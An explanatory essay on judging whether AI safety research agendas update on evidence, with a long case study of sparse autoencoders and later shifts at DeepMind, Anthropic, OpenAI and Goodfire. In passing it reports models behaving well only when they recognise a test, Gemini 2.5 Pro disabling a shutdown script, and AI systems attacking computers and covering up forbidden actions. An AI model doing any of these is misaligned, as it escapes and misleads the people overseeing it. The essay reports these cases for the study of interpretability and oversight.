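# How to tell whether AI safety research agendas update on evidence

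## What it means for a research agenda to update

AI safety research aims to reduce the risk that AI systems cause serious harm. A large part of it, alignment research, tries to build systems that do what people want. Most of the work happens within research agendas, which are sustained lines of work, each with a problem, a favoured method and a reason to think that success would make AI safer. One example is interpretability, which tries to understand what goes on inside a neural network. Foundations, governments and AI companies pay for such agendas for years at a time, usually long before anyone can tell whether the work has reduced any risk.

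A funder can't judge whether an agenda is making progress by how much work it produces. Capable people who work hard for a year nearly always have something to publish, so an agenda that is making no progress can still produce similar numbers of papers and talks, and similar enthusiasm, to one that is. The funder needs to know whether any of the results could have led to a different decision.

An *update* is a change in confidence, method or resources that follows from a result and would have been different if the result had been. *Reaffirmation* is continued support that the agenda would have received whatever the results were. The two can look identical from the outside. A foundation that renews a grant after a good result has updated if a bad result would have ended the grant, and has reaffirmed if it would have renewed the grant anyway. Even a visible change may not be an update. For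 example, a team that drops a tool right after a bad result hasn't updated if it would have dropped the tool anyway because the only person who understood it was leaving.

### Method, goal and theory of change

People who argue about whether an agenda has changed are often talking about different parts of it. In a hypothetical agenda, for example, the goal is a reliable lie detector for AI models. The method is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on a model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer). The theory of change, meaning the stated steps from research output to lower risk, is that companies will run the detector before releasing a model and hold back any model it flags.

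Suppose the probe works on the lies in its training data but fails on new kinds of lie. The team might try a different classifier, which changes the method. It might settle for a detector that catches one narrow type of lie, which changes the goal. Or it might decide that no company would delay a launch because of a detector reading, and use the same probes to study how deception arises during training instead. This changes the theory of change but not the method.

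A team can easily replace its tools every year, and learn something each time, without ever running a test that bears on whether a reliable lie detector is possible or whether anyone would act on one. People also mistake evidence against a method for evidence against the whole agenda. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features that people can interpret, are one method within interpretability, so a bad result for them is not necessarily a bad result for interpretability.

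### How far a result should move a funder

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. Suppose a funder starts at 50% confidence that a method works, and the team runs a test that the method would pass with probability 0.9 if it works and 0.8 if it doesn't. After a pass, the funder's confidence should be

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.45}{0.85} \approx 53\%$$

So a success, which the team will understandably celebrate, is worth three points. Changing a single number, the chance that a useless method would pass anyway, makes a large difference:

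| Test | Chance of a pass if the method works | Chance of a pass if it doesn't | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
| Severe | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% | 11% |

A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. Karl Popper's favourite example was the 1919 test of Einstein's theory of gravity, in which astronomers measured the bending of starlight. *Heads I win, tails you lose?*, a post on the philosophy of testing, quotes Popper admiring the risk Einstein took with a theory that was incompatible with results "which everybody before Einstein would have expected".

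The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a result by how much more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. A pass on the weak test has a ratio of 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, and a pass on the severe test has a ratio of 4.5. Ratios from independent tests multiply, so a funder needs thirteen weak passes in a row to get as much evidence as one severe pass provides.

On the weak test, a fail shifts the funder's estimate by seventeen points and a pass by only three, so a team that publishes only its passes withholds the more informative results. Selective reporting can also ruin a severe test. If a team makes ten independent attempts at the severe test and reports only the best, a useless method will produce at least one pass about 89% of the time ($1 - 0.8^{10}$), and a method that works will almost always produce one. The likelihood ratio drops to about 1.1, and a funder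 who hears only about the pass will raise their estimate to 82% when it should be 53%.

For any test, the possible confidences afterwards, weighted by how likely they are, average out to the confidence beforehand. The funder in the weak test expects a pass 85% of the time, and 0.85 × 53% plus 0.15 × 33% equals the original 50%. A funder who already knows that next year's results will raise their confidence, however they turn out, isn't updating on them.

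Bayes' rule doesn't supply the probabilities. Nobody can look up the chance that a useless method would pass a given benchmark, and two reasonable people might estimate it at 0.8 and 0.2. Still, that is the number to argue about, and a funder can ask for estimates of it before the test runs.

### Why a failed test can leave an agenda standing

In the table, failing the severe test lowers confidence from 50% to 11%. Real failures are rarely this easy to interpret, because every test also relies on assumptions other than "the method works".

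Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, made this point with an experiment on light. Newton's theory that light consists of fast projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem argued that this result counted against the whole group of assumptions behind the prediction, including those about how matter attracts and repels the projectiles. It showed that at least one of them was wrong, but not which one. He thought physicists could have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had cared to. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out what is wrong from the symptoms of the whole patient, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and check each wheel.

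W. V. Quine later extended the idea from physics to all beliefs about the world, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine thesis. The failed lie detector is an example. Probes may be unable to detect lies, or the team may have mislabelled the training examples, read the wrong layer of the network, or picked a model too small to lie consistently. According to the philosopher Milena Ivanova, Duhem offered no rule for deciding what to blame, and thought scientists would fall back on intuition.

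Blaming an auxiliary assumption sounds like an excuse, but it can be correct reasoning. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, works through the probabilities. Call the central claim *h*, the auxiliary assumption *a* and the failed result *d*. Suppose the failure is impossible if both *h* and *a* are true, and certain otherwise. Then

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{1 - P(a \mid h)}{1 - P(a \mid h)\,P(h)}\; P(h)$$

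Suppose a prediction follows from a central claim at 90% and an independent auxiliary assumption at 50% taken together. If the prediction fails, the central claim falls only to about 82%, while the auxiliary falls to about 9%. If the starting probabilities are swapped, the central claim falls to about 9%.

In astronomy, keeping a theory after a failed prediction and blaming something else has sometimes been right and sometimes wrong. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Le Verrier and Adams kept Newton's theory and blamed an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune a year later. Le Verrier then explained Mercury's unexpected orbit the same way, proposing a planet named Vulcan. Many astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it didn't exist. Einstein's general relativity later showed that the fault lay with Newton's theory.

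New excuses cannot protect a claim indefinitely. Suppose the 90% claim keeps failing and its defenders offer a new 50% auxiliary hypothesis each time. Under Gershman's assumptions, each failure halves the odds that the claim is true, so confidence falls from 90% to 82%, then 69%, 53% and 36%. Continuing after the first failure is reasonable, but by the fourth the claim is more likely false than true, even though each excuse was as plausible as the one before.

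Philosophers dispute how much the Bayesian treatment solves. Michael Strevens, whose *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001) is the source of Gershman's equation, thought the earlier standard version begged the question against anyone who holds that the problem has no solution. Deborah Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, rejects the whole approach. She argues that it doesn't settle which hypothesis to reject, while scientists often settle this by testing the auxiliaries separately. Mayo's point is more useful to a funder. If the team thinks bad labels made the probe fail, it can relabel the data and run the probe again. The funder should notice if the team blames an auxiliary but never tests it.

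Another problem with the equation is that it treats every 90% alike. A researcher who reached 90% because an argument seemed compelling gets the same protection as one whose method has passed severe tests. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990) that defending a theory after a failure is rational only if the theory already has "money in the bank", meaning that it has passed severe tests by predicting things that would be a strange coincidence if it were false. A young agenda hasn't had time to pass any such tests, and it isn't obvious how long a funder should wait for it to pass one.

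### Lakatos and the missing time limit

Meehl was drawing on the philosopher Imre Lakatos. In *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, Lakatos (1978) judges a whole series of theories over time, which makes his account a natural fit for research agendas. Each research programme has a *hard core* of commitments that its members will not give up, and a *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust or replace to save the core. Newton's laws of motion and gravity were a hard core. When a planet was not where Newtonians predicted, they looked for a fault in their auxiliary assumptions, such as those about refraction in the atmosphere.

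Lakatos did not count unexplained failures against a research programme, because every programme has some at every stage. He called a programme *progressive* as long as it keeps predicting new facts and those predictions succeed at least now and then. In Lakatos's telling, Halley used Newton's theory to calculate that a comet would return in seventy-two years, and it did, after both men were dead. A programme is *degenerating* when it only explains, after the event, facts that were discovered by chance or predicted by a rival.

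The invented lie-detector agenda might have as its hard core the claim that models represent lying in a form that a classifier can read. Suppose the classifier fails and the team blames the choice of layer. The agenda is progressing if the revised account correctly predicts which layer will work in models the team hasn't tried. It is degenerating if each revision explains last year's failure and predicts nothing else. In either case, the team has changed its method and can describe the change as learning.

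Lakatos wanted leniency for young programmes, which "may take decades before they get off the ground". The kinetic theory of heat lagged behind its rival for decades, then overtook it in 1905 by explaining Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny particles in a fluid. William Prout proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Measurements contradicted this, and Prout blamed impure samples. His followers had considerable success overhauling the chemistry of purification, but in 1860 the chemist Stas gave up and declared the idea without foundation. Lakatos counts Prout's idea as a programme that others later carried through.

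In an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), Paul Feyerabend pointed out that such standards have practical force only with a time limit. Without one, they are a "verbal ornament", since apparent degeneration may be the start of a much longer advance. But someone can answer any limit with "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

Lakatos answered that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with advising people what to do. In Lakatos's view, a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as its poor record stays public: "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". Lakatos nonetheless advised that journal editors should refuse to publish such scientists' papers and that research foundations "should refuse money". He conceded in a footnote that these decisions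 take common sense and will sometimes be controversial.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes a dilemma. If funders act on a verdict that a research programme is degenerating, they will end some programmes that would have recovered, but if nobody acts on it, it's hard to see what the verdict is for. The entry calls this an open problem and gives an embarrassing example. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active encouragement, judged that the programme explaining group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported large rises in scores from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

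Still, Lakatos's answer works better for funders than for philosophers. A researcher can gamble a career on a long shot, but a funder always has other uses for the money. Lakatos's test for dropping a programme was also comparative, since it required a rival that explained the programme's successes and then explained more. Funders set a time limit whenever they renew a grant, whether or not philosophy can justify one. A stopping rule at least makes that choice deliberate, because it fixes the condition for ending the work before the results are known.

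### Why AI safety is a hard case

AI safety researchers worry most about systems that may not exist yet. *Disagreements about Alignment*, a forum post from around 2022, contrasts this with ordinary science, where rival frameworks predict different outcomes, somebody runs the experiment, and the worse framework loses support over time. Rival alignment strategies disagree most about artificial general intelligence, which the post defines as AI at least as capable as people across a range of domains, and researchers had no such system to test. If the first one has to be safe, they might never get a trial run. The post describes a spectrum of opinion about whether aligning today's systems is evidence about aligning more capable ones, from good evidence at the optimistic end to no evidence at the pessimistic end.

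The extreme pessimist assigns every experiment on current models a likelihood ratio of one. That position is coherent, but anyone who holds it and funds experimental work on current models is reaffirming, because no result could change their mind about the strategy. Someone between the extremes gives results partial weight. Suppose there's an even chance that the severe test carries over to future systems, and that if it doesn't, a pass is 55% likely whether or not the method will work on them. Then a pass moves a funder who was 50% confident in the method to about 66%, instead of 82%. Models have become much more capable since the post appeared, so anyone not at the pessimistic extreme should now give results more weight.

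People on the field's forums have also argued over whether alignment is a science at all. One critic objected mainly to the field's vagueness, and less to its lack of experiments. The critic argued that a mathematician can find a counterexample and a historian can find contrary evidence, but nobody can refute a field that leaves its definitions loose. Others called this an unfair caricature. They drew on Thomas Kuhn, who described mature science as work within a paradigm, a shared package of problems and expected solutions. They said alignment is "pre-paradigmatic" because it doesn't have a paradigm yet, and that mathematics and history show a field can do without experiments. As an example of a loose idea becoming precise, they cited *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which spelled out the informal argument that a system trained on one goal might come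 to pursue another. They granted that other ideas remained unfinished, such as corrigibility, roughly a system's openness to correction. The critic replied that Kuhn also thought pre-paradigmatic work was rarely rigorous or true.

Both sides have a point, but the complaint about vagueness matters more to a funder than the label. Research that no experiment can test may still update, because people can find errors in a proof or a conceptual argument, but an agenda can't update if its terms are loose enough to fit any outcome. *Disagreements about Alignment* adds that the field shouldn't expect its disputes to settle on their own. Researchers can build better interpretability tools for years ("rowing", in the post's terms) without examining whether those tools would make a very capable system safe ("steering"). The lie-detector team does the same when it replaces its probes but leaves its theory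 of change untested.

The field's small size makes this worse. Funders, researchers and reviewers are often the same people, so those best placed to judge that an agenda has failed may be judging a colleague's work. A related concern raised in the post is that one person's or group's views could come to dominate any effort to compare agendas.

### The trail an update leaves

Nobody can observe what a funder would have done if a result had gone the other way, so evidence of an update has to be indirect. The best available evidence is a dated record of a stated prediction, followed by a result and then a change in staffing, funding or claims.

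The prediction fixes what would have counted as failure. Without one, a team can decide afterwards that a disappointing test was only exploratory. The result has to include failures, for the reasons the weak test shows, and it has to reach someone with the power to act on it. The change can be researchers moving to other projects, a funder shrinking or enlarging a programme, or a team withdrawing or narrowing a published claim. Rewording a claim takes almost no effort, so a change in budget is usually better evidence of an update than a softened sentence in an introduction.

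Staffing and budget records alone can mislead about whether an agenda updated on evidence. Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, complained that theories in the "soft" areas of psychology tend to be neither refuted nor corroborated, and simply drop away as people lose interest. An agenda that fades this way will lose people and funding without any result having prompted the loss, and a later reader could easily mistake the decline for a response to evidence. An agenda that keeps all its people and funding may still have updated, if its researchers had staked both on a prediction that could have failed but didn't.

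## Sparse autoencoders: the tests and what laboratories did next

In 2023, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were one of the most promising methods in interpretability. By 2026, several of their developers had stopped trying to perfect them. Some of those developers published their failed predictions and their reasons for changing course, so this is the best-documented recent case of evidence against an alignment method.

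### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every layer it represents each token as an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Anyone with access to the model can read the numbers, but it isn't obvious what they mean. A natural place to look for meaning is the neuron, a single unit in the network that outputs one number. However, many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

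The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. This can work because any one passage of text involves only a few concepts.

An SAE tries to undo the mixing. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record the activation vectors at one layer. They then train a small network with two parts. The encoder converts each vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $f$, and the decoder tries to rebuild the vector from that list:

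$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction that belongs to one feature, so the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the active features' directions, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the vector. The second penalises active features, so most of the list ends up as zeros. A popular variant drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ strongest features. Researchers then collect the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and a person or another language model writes a label for the feature, such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

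A linear probe looks for one concept at a time and needs examples that people have already labelled. An SAE needs no labels, so researchers might use it to find concepts they hadn't thought to look for.

### What its backers hoped for

*Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and used an SAE to find better units, called features, in a small one-layer model. In its summary of the paper, Anthropic hoped that such features would eventually let people monitor and steer models from the inside, and thought the next main obstacle was "engineering rather than science". The engineering went well, and in 2024 Anthropic found features for millions of concepts in Claude Sonnet, its mid-sized commercial model. According to *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, a post about the release, the features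 responded to the same concept across languages and in more than one medium.

People who worked on SAEs had different theories of change. Some hoped for "enumerative safety", which depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what goes on inside a model. Others wanted a rough guide to what a model might be doing, which they could then check by other means. The same bad result should therefore have changed some people's views much more than others'.

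### Why the early scores looked good

Early SAEs did well on two kinds of score. One measured how closely the SAE rebuilt the activations, often as *explained variance*, the share of the variation in the activations that the rebuilt version captures. The other, the auto-interpretability score, measured whether the features made sense. A language model read passages that activated a feature and wrote an explanation of it. The score was based on how well a language model could then use that explanation to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones in other passages.

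Reconstruction was a weak test because SAEs are trained to do it. A good score shows that the training worked, but an SAE could get one with features that have little to do with the model's own concepts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 on SAEs, later admitted that it didn't know what a lower but non-zero error meant, or how low the error had to be.

Auto-interpretability looked like a harder test, since nothing in an SAE's training rewards features for making sense to people. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether it was. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and on randomised copies of the same models, including copies in which every parameter was random. A fully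 random copy has learned nothing, so an SAE can't find any learned concepts in it. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, so that no feature could have a consistent meaning.

They sampled 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations. The control did little better than guessing, as expected. But for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the explanation scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, and the reconstruction scores were often similar.

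Heap and colleagues suspect that a random network still preserves, or even amplifies, some of the structure in its input text. A feature that responds to one particular word is easy to explain, so it will score well whether or not the network has learned anything. When the researchers measured how many different tokens activated each feature, they found a difference that the standard scores had missed. In trained models, but not in random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as features representing abstract concepts would.

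So for larger models, a high auto-interpretability score was weak evidence that an SAE had found learned concepts, with a likelihood ratio close to one. The score had worked better on small models. Bricken and colleagues had compared trained and random one-layer models and found that the scores differed. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap between trained and random models in the smallest Pythia models, and the gap narrowed as model size increased. The score had passed a reasonable check on the kind of model where the method began, but it became less informative as researchers moved to the models they cared about.

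### Tests with a better chance of failing

If SAE features are the model's own basic units, then SAEs of different sizes should find largely the same features. Leask and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of the features added information that the smaller SAE had missed, and others could replace features it already had. They also trained an SAE on the features of another SAE and found that many of those features split into parts. For example, a feature for Einstein split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

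This was a severe test of the claim that SAEs find one true set of units, and the claim failed. The result is much weaker evidence about whether SAEs are useful, since someone who only wants a rough guide can use features of any size.

Researchers don't know the true features of a real model, which made it hard to tell whether an SAE had found them. In February 2026 Korznikov and colleagues instead tested SAEs on artificial activations built from features they had chosen. Three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7 to 9% of the known features, while explaining about 71% of the variance. An SAE that worked as its backers had hoped should have recovered most of the features, so this was also a severe test. The result also showed that explained variance can be misleading, because an SAE can capture most of the variation by finding the few features that contribute most to it, or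 by blending several features into one. How far the result applies to real models depends on how closely their features resemble the artificial ones.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Google DeepMind made its decision before the artificial-feature test. In March 2025 its team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether SAEs were useful for practical jobs, or downstream tasks. The team had stopped relying on scores because it reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make possible something that simpler methods couldn't do.

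The team looked for a task that they could measure objectively, that other people cared about, and that might favour SAEs. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Many harmful requests come with a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get past a model's safety training. The team trained classifiers on some jailbreaks and tested them on others.

The classifiers were either linear probes, which could use every number in the activation vector, or SAE probes, which could use only a few SAE features. The team expected the SAE probes to cope better with new jailbreaks. A linear probe can pick up on many accidental patterns in the training data at once, such as harmful requests happening to contain more exclamation marks, but a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be more likely to choose the ones that matter.

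The prediction failed. The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe that used about twenty features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The SAE probes did help in one way, by making accidental patterns in the training data easy to see. The team removed these patterns before the final comparison, which slightly favoured the linear probes because they might otherwise have learned them. The team thought it could probably have found the patterns without SAEs, given more time.

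Smith and colleagues called the result disheartening but not enough to justify a change of direction on its own. They also cited negative results from other groups on probing, steering models and "unlearning" (removing particular knowledge from a model). The successes they knew of were mostly in niche or contrived settings. They wrote that no single failure warranted a strong update, but that if SAEs were really a big step forward, it shouldn't have been so hard to find a case where they clearly beat simpler methods.

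Likelihood ratios support this way of reasoning. Three independent failures that each halve the odds would lower a funder's confidence from 50% to about 11%, the same drop as one failure on the severe test in the earlier table. The real failures involved similar SAEs and sometimes similar tasks, so they weren't independent and should lower confidence somewhat less.

### Whether the result counted against SAEs or interpretability

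Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the DeepMind experiment had shown. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE, one that broke activations into human concepts with nothing missing, might not have beaten a linear probe. According to Marks, the experiment really tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, an idea that might have been true but isn't specific to SAEs. Marks thought the failure was evidence against interpretability in general more than against SAEs, and only in a setting where there had been little reason to expect interpretability to help.

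The disagreement is about how likely a good SAE would be to win the comparison. Suppose a funder starts at 50% confidence that an SAE has found the right concepts, and thinks a bad SAE would win 10% of the time. If a good SAE would win 70% of the time, a loss lowers the funder's confidence to 25%. If a good SAE would win only 20% of the time, as someone who agreed with Marks might say, a loss lowers it only to 47%. These numbers are invented, but DeepMind and Marks could have made the result easier to interpret by writing down their own estimates before the experiment.

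Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the team's update rested on many failures as well as on known flaws in SAEs, such as missing features. He argued that if SAEs are to be judged by their usefulness, then doing worse than linear probes on a useful task counts against them whatever the cause. He would have been happy with an SAE probe that came close, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Smith and colleagues were more cautious on this point. They thought the SAE might be bad at learning the concept of harmful intent, or that the model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE would have been working as intended.

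Marks's objection counted against interpretability as a whole, which is Marks's own field, even though it could look like a move to save the protective belt. Marks argued that when an ordinary method outperforms SAEs, including linear probes used only as classifiers, people should usually conclude that interpretability is less needed than they had thought. Marks reported making such an update after an "auditing game", in which researchers tried to discover the hidden goal of a model that others had trained. Searching the training data by meaning had worked well there without looking inside the model.

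Marks also proposed a fairer test, in which people read the SAE features and decide which ones a classifier may use. Marks and colleagues had done this earlier with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They found and removed the gender features without needing any examples labelled by gender. Someone later showed that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepted that the task was easier than it had seemed, and became less confident that the method would work on harder problems. Marks still thought interpretability could solve problems of this kind when no suitable labelled data exist.

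By the end of the exchange, Marks and another participant agreed on a modest description of SAEs as a form of clustering, a standard way to sort unlabelled data into groups. Marks reported having always treated them this way. People who had hoped for enumerative safety, however, "probably do have a big update to make".

### Google DeepMind's two changes of direction

DeepMind made its first change in March 2025, when it gave lower priority to research on understanding and improving SAEs. This comes close to the kind of update defined in the previous section. The team expected one result, got another, and moved its effort elsewhere. It also explained that good performance, ideally better than that of the simpler methods, would have been a sign that SAEs deserved further work. The main weakness in the record is that outsiders learned of the prediction from posts DeepMind published after the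 result. Even so, the team published a failure that reflected badly on its own previous year of work. The editors of LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, promoted the post reporting that failure, partly because it was careful about how much to update.

The second change was larger. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, announced that the team had given up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks and would practise "pragmatic interpretability" instead. Each project would have a "North Star", a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, and a proxy task that measures progress towards that goal on today's models. To judge a proxy task, the team asks whether success on it would make them believe they were closer to the goal. Researchers should try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only when those fail.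 They should also limit open-ended exploration to a set period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a proxy task.

The DeepMind team's favourite example was Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it thought it was in one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The DeepMind team said that a year earlier it would have predicted that SAEs would make this sort of steering easier. This was a second failed prediction, though the team again reported it after the fact.

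DeepMind's researchers wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they clarified in the instructions that shutdown took priority over the task, the model always complied. They didn't need SAEs, or any other way of looking inside the model, to explain the behavior or fix it.

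It is less clear how much of the second change followed from results. Google DeepMind said it was disappointed with the progress of ambitious interpretability, both its own and other people's. For instance, as SAEs got larger, they kept finding concepts that smaller ones had missed, and the remaining error showed no sign of going away. But the team also gave reasons unrelated to failure. Newer models showed far more interesting behaviour to study, and the team thought advanced AI might be close enough that it should favour work that would be useful soon. It thought the strongest argument was that the new approach seemed to be working. Those reasons might have been enough for the pivot even if SAEs had done somewhat better.

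In this second change, the team changed its goal as well as its tool. It said that in a strictly technical sense it was giving up, because it had dropped the aim of complete reverse-engineering. Its larger aim, that advanced AI should go well, stayed the same, but it no longer thought that this required near-complete understanding. In a companion post, Google DeepMind said it would favour theories of change that didn't need very confident explanations. For example, researchers may not be able to fully prove that a model is aligned, but they can still investigate whether a single harmful act came from scheming or confusion.

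SAEs remained in this plan as a tool for exploration. In one project, researchers using SAEs to study hallucinations unexpectedly found features that seemed to show whether a model recognised the person or thing in a question. By turning these features up or down, they could make the model invent an answer, or respond "I don't know" to an easy question. DeepMind concluded that SAEs are good for discovering things nobody expected, but that once researchers know what they are looking for, they do better to build a dataset and study it directly. The team acknowledged one counterexample: SAEs seemed better than other methods at detecting personal information, though they did worse when the text was only in English. Three weeks after the December post, DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of SAEs and related tools for its open models. This is consistent with its stated view, but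 a funder who looked only at its releases could have concluded that nothing had changed.

One commenter objected that the new approach would steer people away from important discoveries, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years. DeepMind's team agreed that some of the field should do open-ended work, but thought that too many researchers already preferred it and that many gave up on unproductive ideas too late rather than too early. Nobody has a good way to measure whether giving up too late or too early is more common in interpretability, so this part of the argument rests on judgement.

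Proxy tasks can also mislead. The team's example was a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It could get an excellent score on a benchmark and still miss real deception. A proxy task can show that an agenda is failing, which reconstruction scores could hardly do, but someone still has to keep checking that the task measures the right thing.

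### Anthropic's slower shift

Anthropic kept working on SAEs after DeepMind dropped them. Its researchers were still publishing small improvements on their site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, in October 2025. The May 2026 *Circuits Updates* included a study of which features will change a model's behaviour when researchers adjust them.

That month the company also introduced a different kind of autoencoder, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). It uses two copies of a language model. The first turns an activation vector into a description in ordinary language, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee a true explanation, so in principle the method is open to the same worry as SAEs. The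 researchers therefore tested whether it helped AI agents investigate a model that its trainers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the new tool did better than those using baseline methods. During Anthropic's checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool also revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output, and the team confirmed the tool's findings by independent methods.

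Marks and Subhash Kantamneni, who both worked on the new tool, had links to the earlier debate. Kantamneni had been the first author of one of the negative studies of SAE probes that DeepMind cited in March 2025. Their involvement doesn't prove that the negative results led to the new tool, but it shows that some of the people who knew those results best went on to build an alternative and test it against baselines.

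In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change in its goals. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team had previously focused on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the preceding year, Lindsey wrote, it had moved towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing how models think.

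The change resembles DeepMind's, but Lindsey leads with different reasons. Models can increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor by reading their output. There have also been incidents to investigate, including some where AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, and interpretability is a natural way to find out.

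These are good reasons to redirect a team, but they would have applied even if every test of SAEs had gone well. To the extent that they drove the decision, Anthropic was responding to evidence about AI models and what safety work needs, not to evidence that its old method had failed. A funder should record these two kinds of response separately, because a team that moves to more urgent work may still believe its original agenda was succeeding.

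### OpenAI's thinner record

OpenAI had been one of the main developers of SAEs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) describes one with 16 million features, trained on the activations of GPT-4. Four days after DeepMind announced its pivot, Leo Gao published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks. Gao pointed to newer OpenAI research that trained language models with most of their internal connections set to zero, so that the rest would be easier to trace. This approach keeps the ambitious goal but changes the tool, whereas DeepMind lowered the goal and kept SAEs for exploration. But one researcher's post is weak evidence of what OpenAI decided, or of whether results about SAEs influenced it.

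In November 2026 The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire, an interpretability company. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Goodfire's Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who had recently argued that the field never needed SAEs.

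### Goodfire and the return to neurons

Goodfire began with SAEs. For *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, it trained one on an open model from Meta, labelled the SAE's features automatically and used them to change the model's behaviour. It later ran into the same problem as DeepMind. According to notes to an interview with Goodfire staff, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, SAE features sometimes did worse than classifiers trained on raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal information.

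Goodfire aims to let people understand and deliberately shape what models learn. Its *Intentional Design* says that the company is "not attached to any individual technique" for doing this. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, the company expects to need several tools for different parts of a model. This flexibility makes it easy to abandon a tool that isn't working. It also means that no result about a single tool can count for much against the larger aim, which would need its own test.

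Unlike the earlier tests, Cammarata's argument challenged the reason for building SAEs, which was that neurons seemed unreadable. The evidence for this had looked strong in 2023. Bricken and colleagues had rated neurons in their small model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. DeepMind's comparison of SAEs with linear probes didn't re-examine this evidence.

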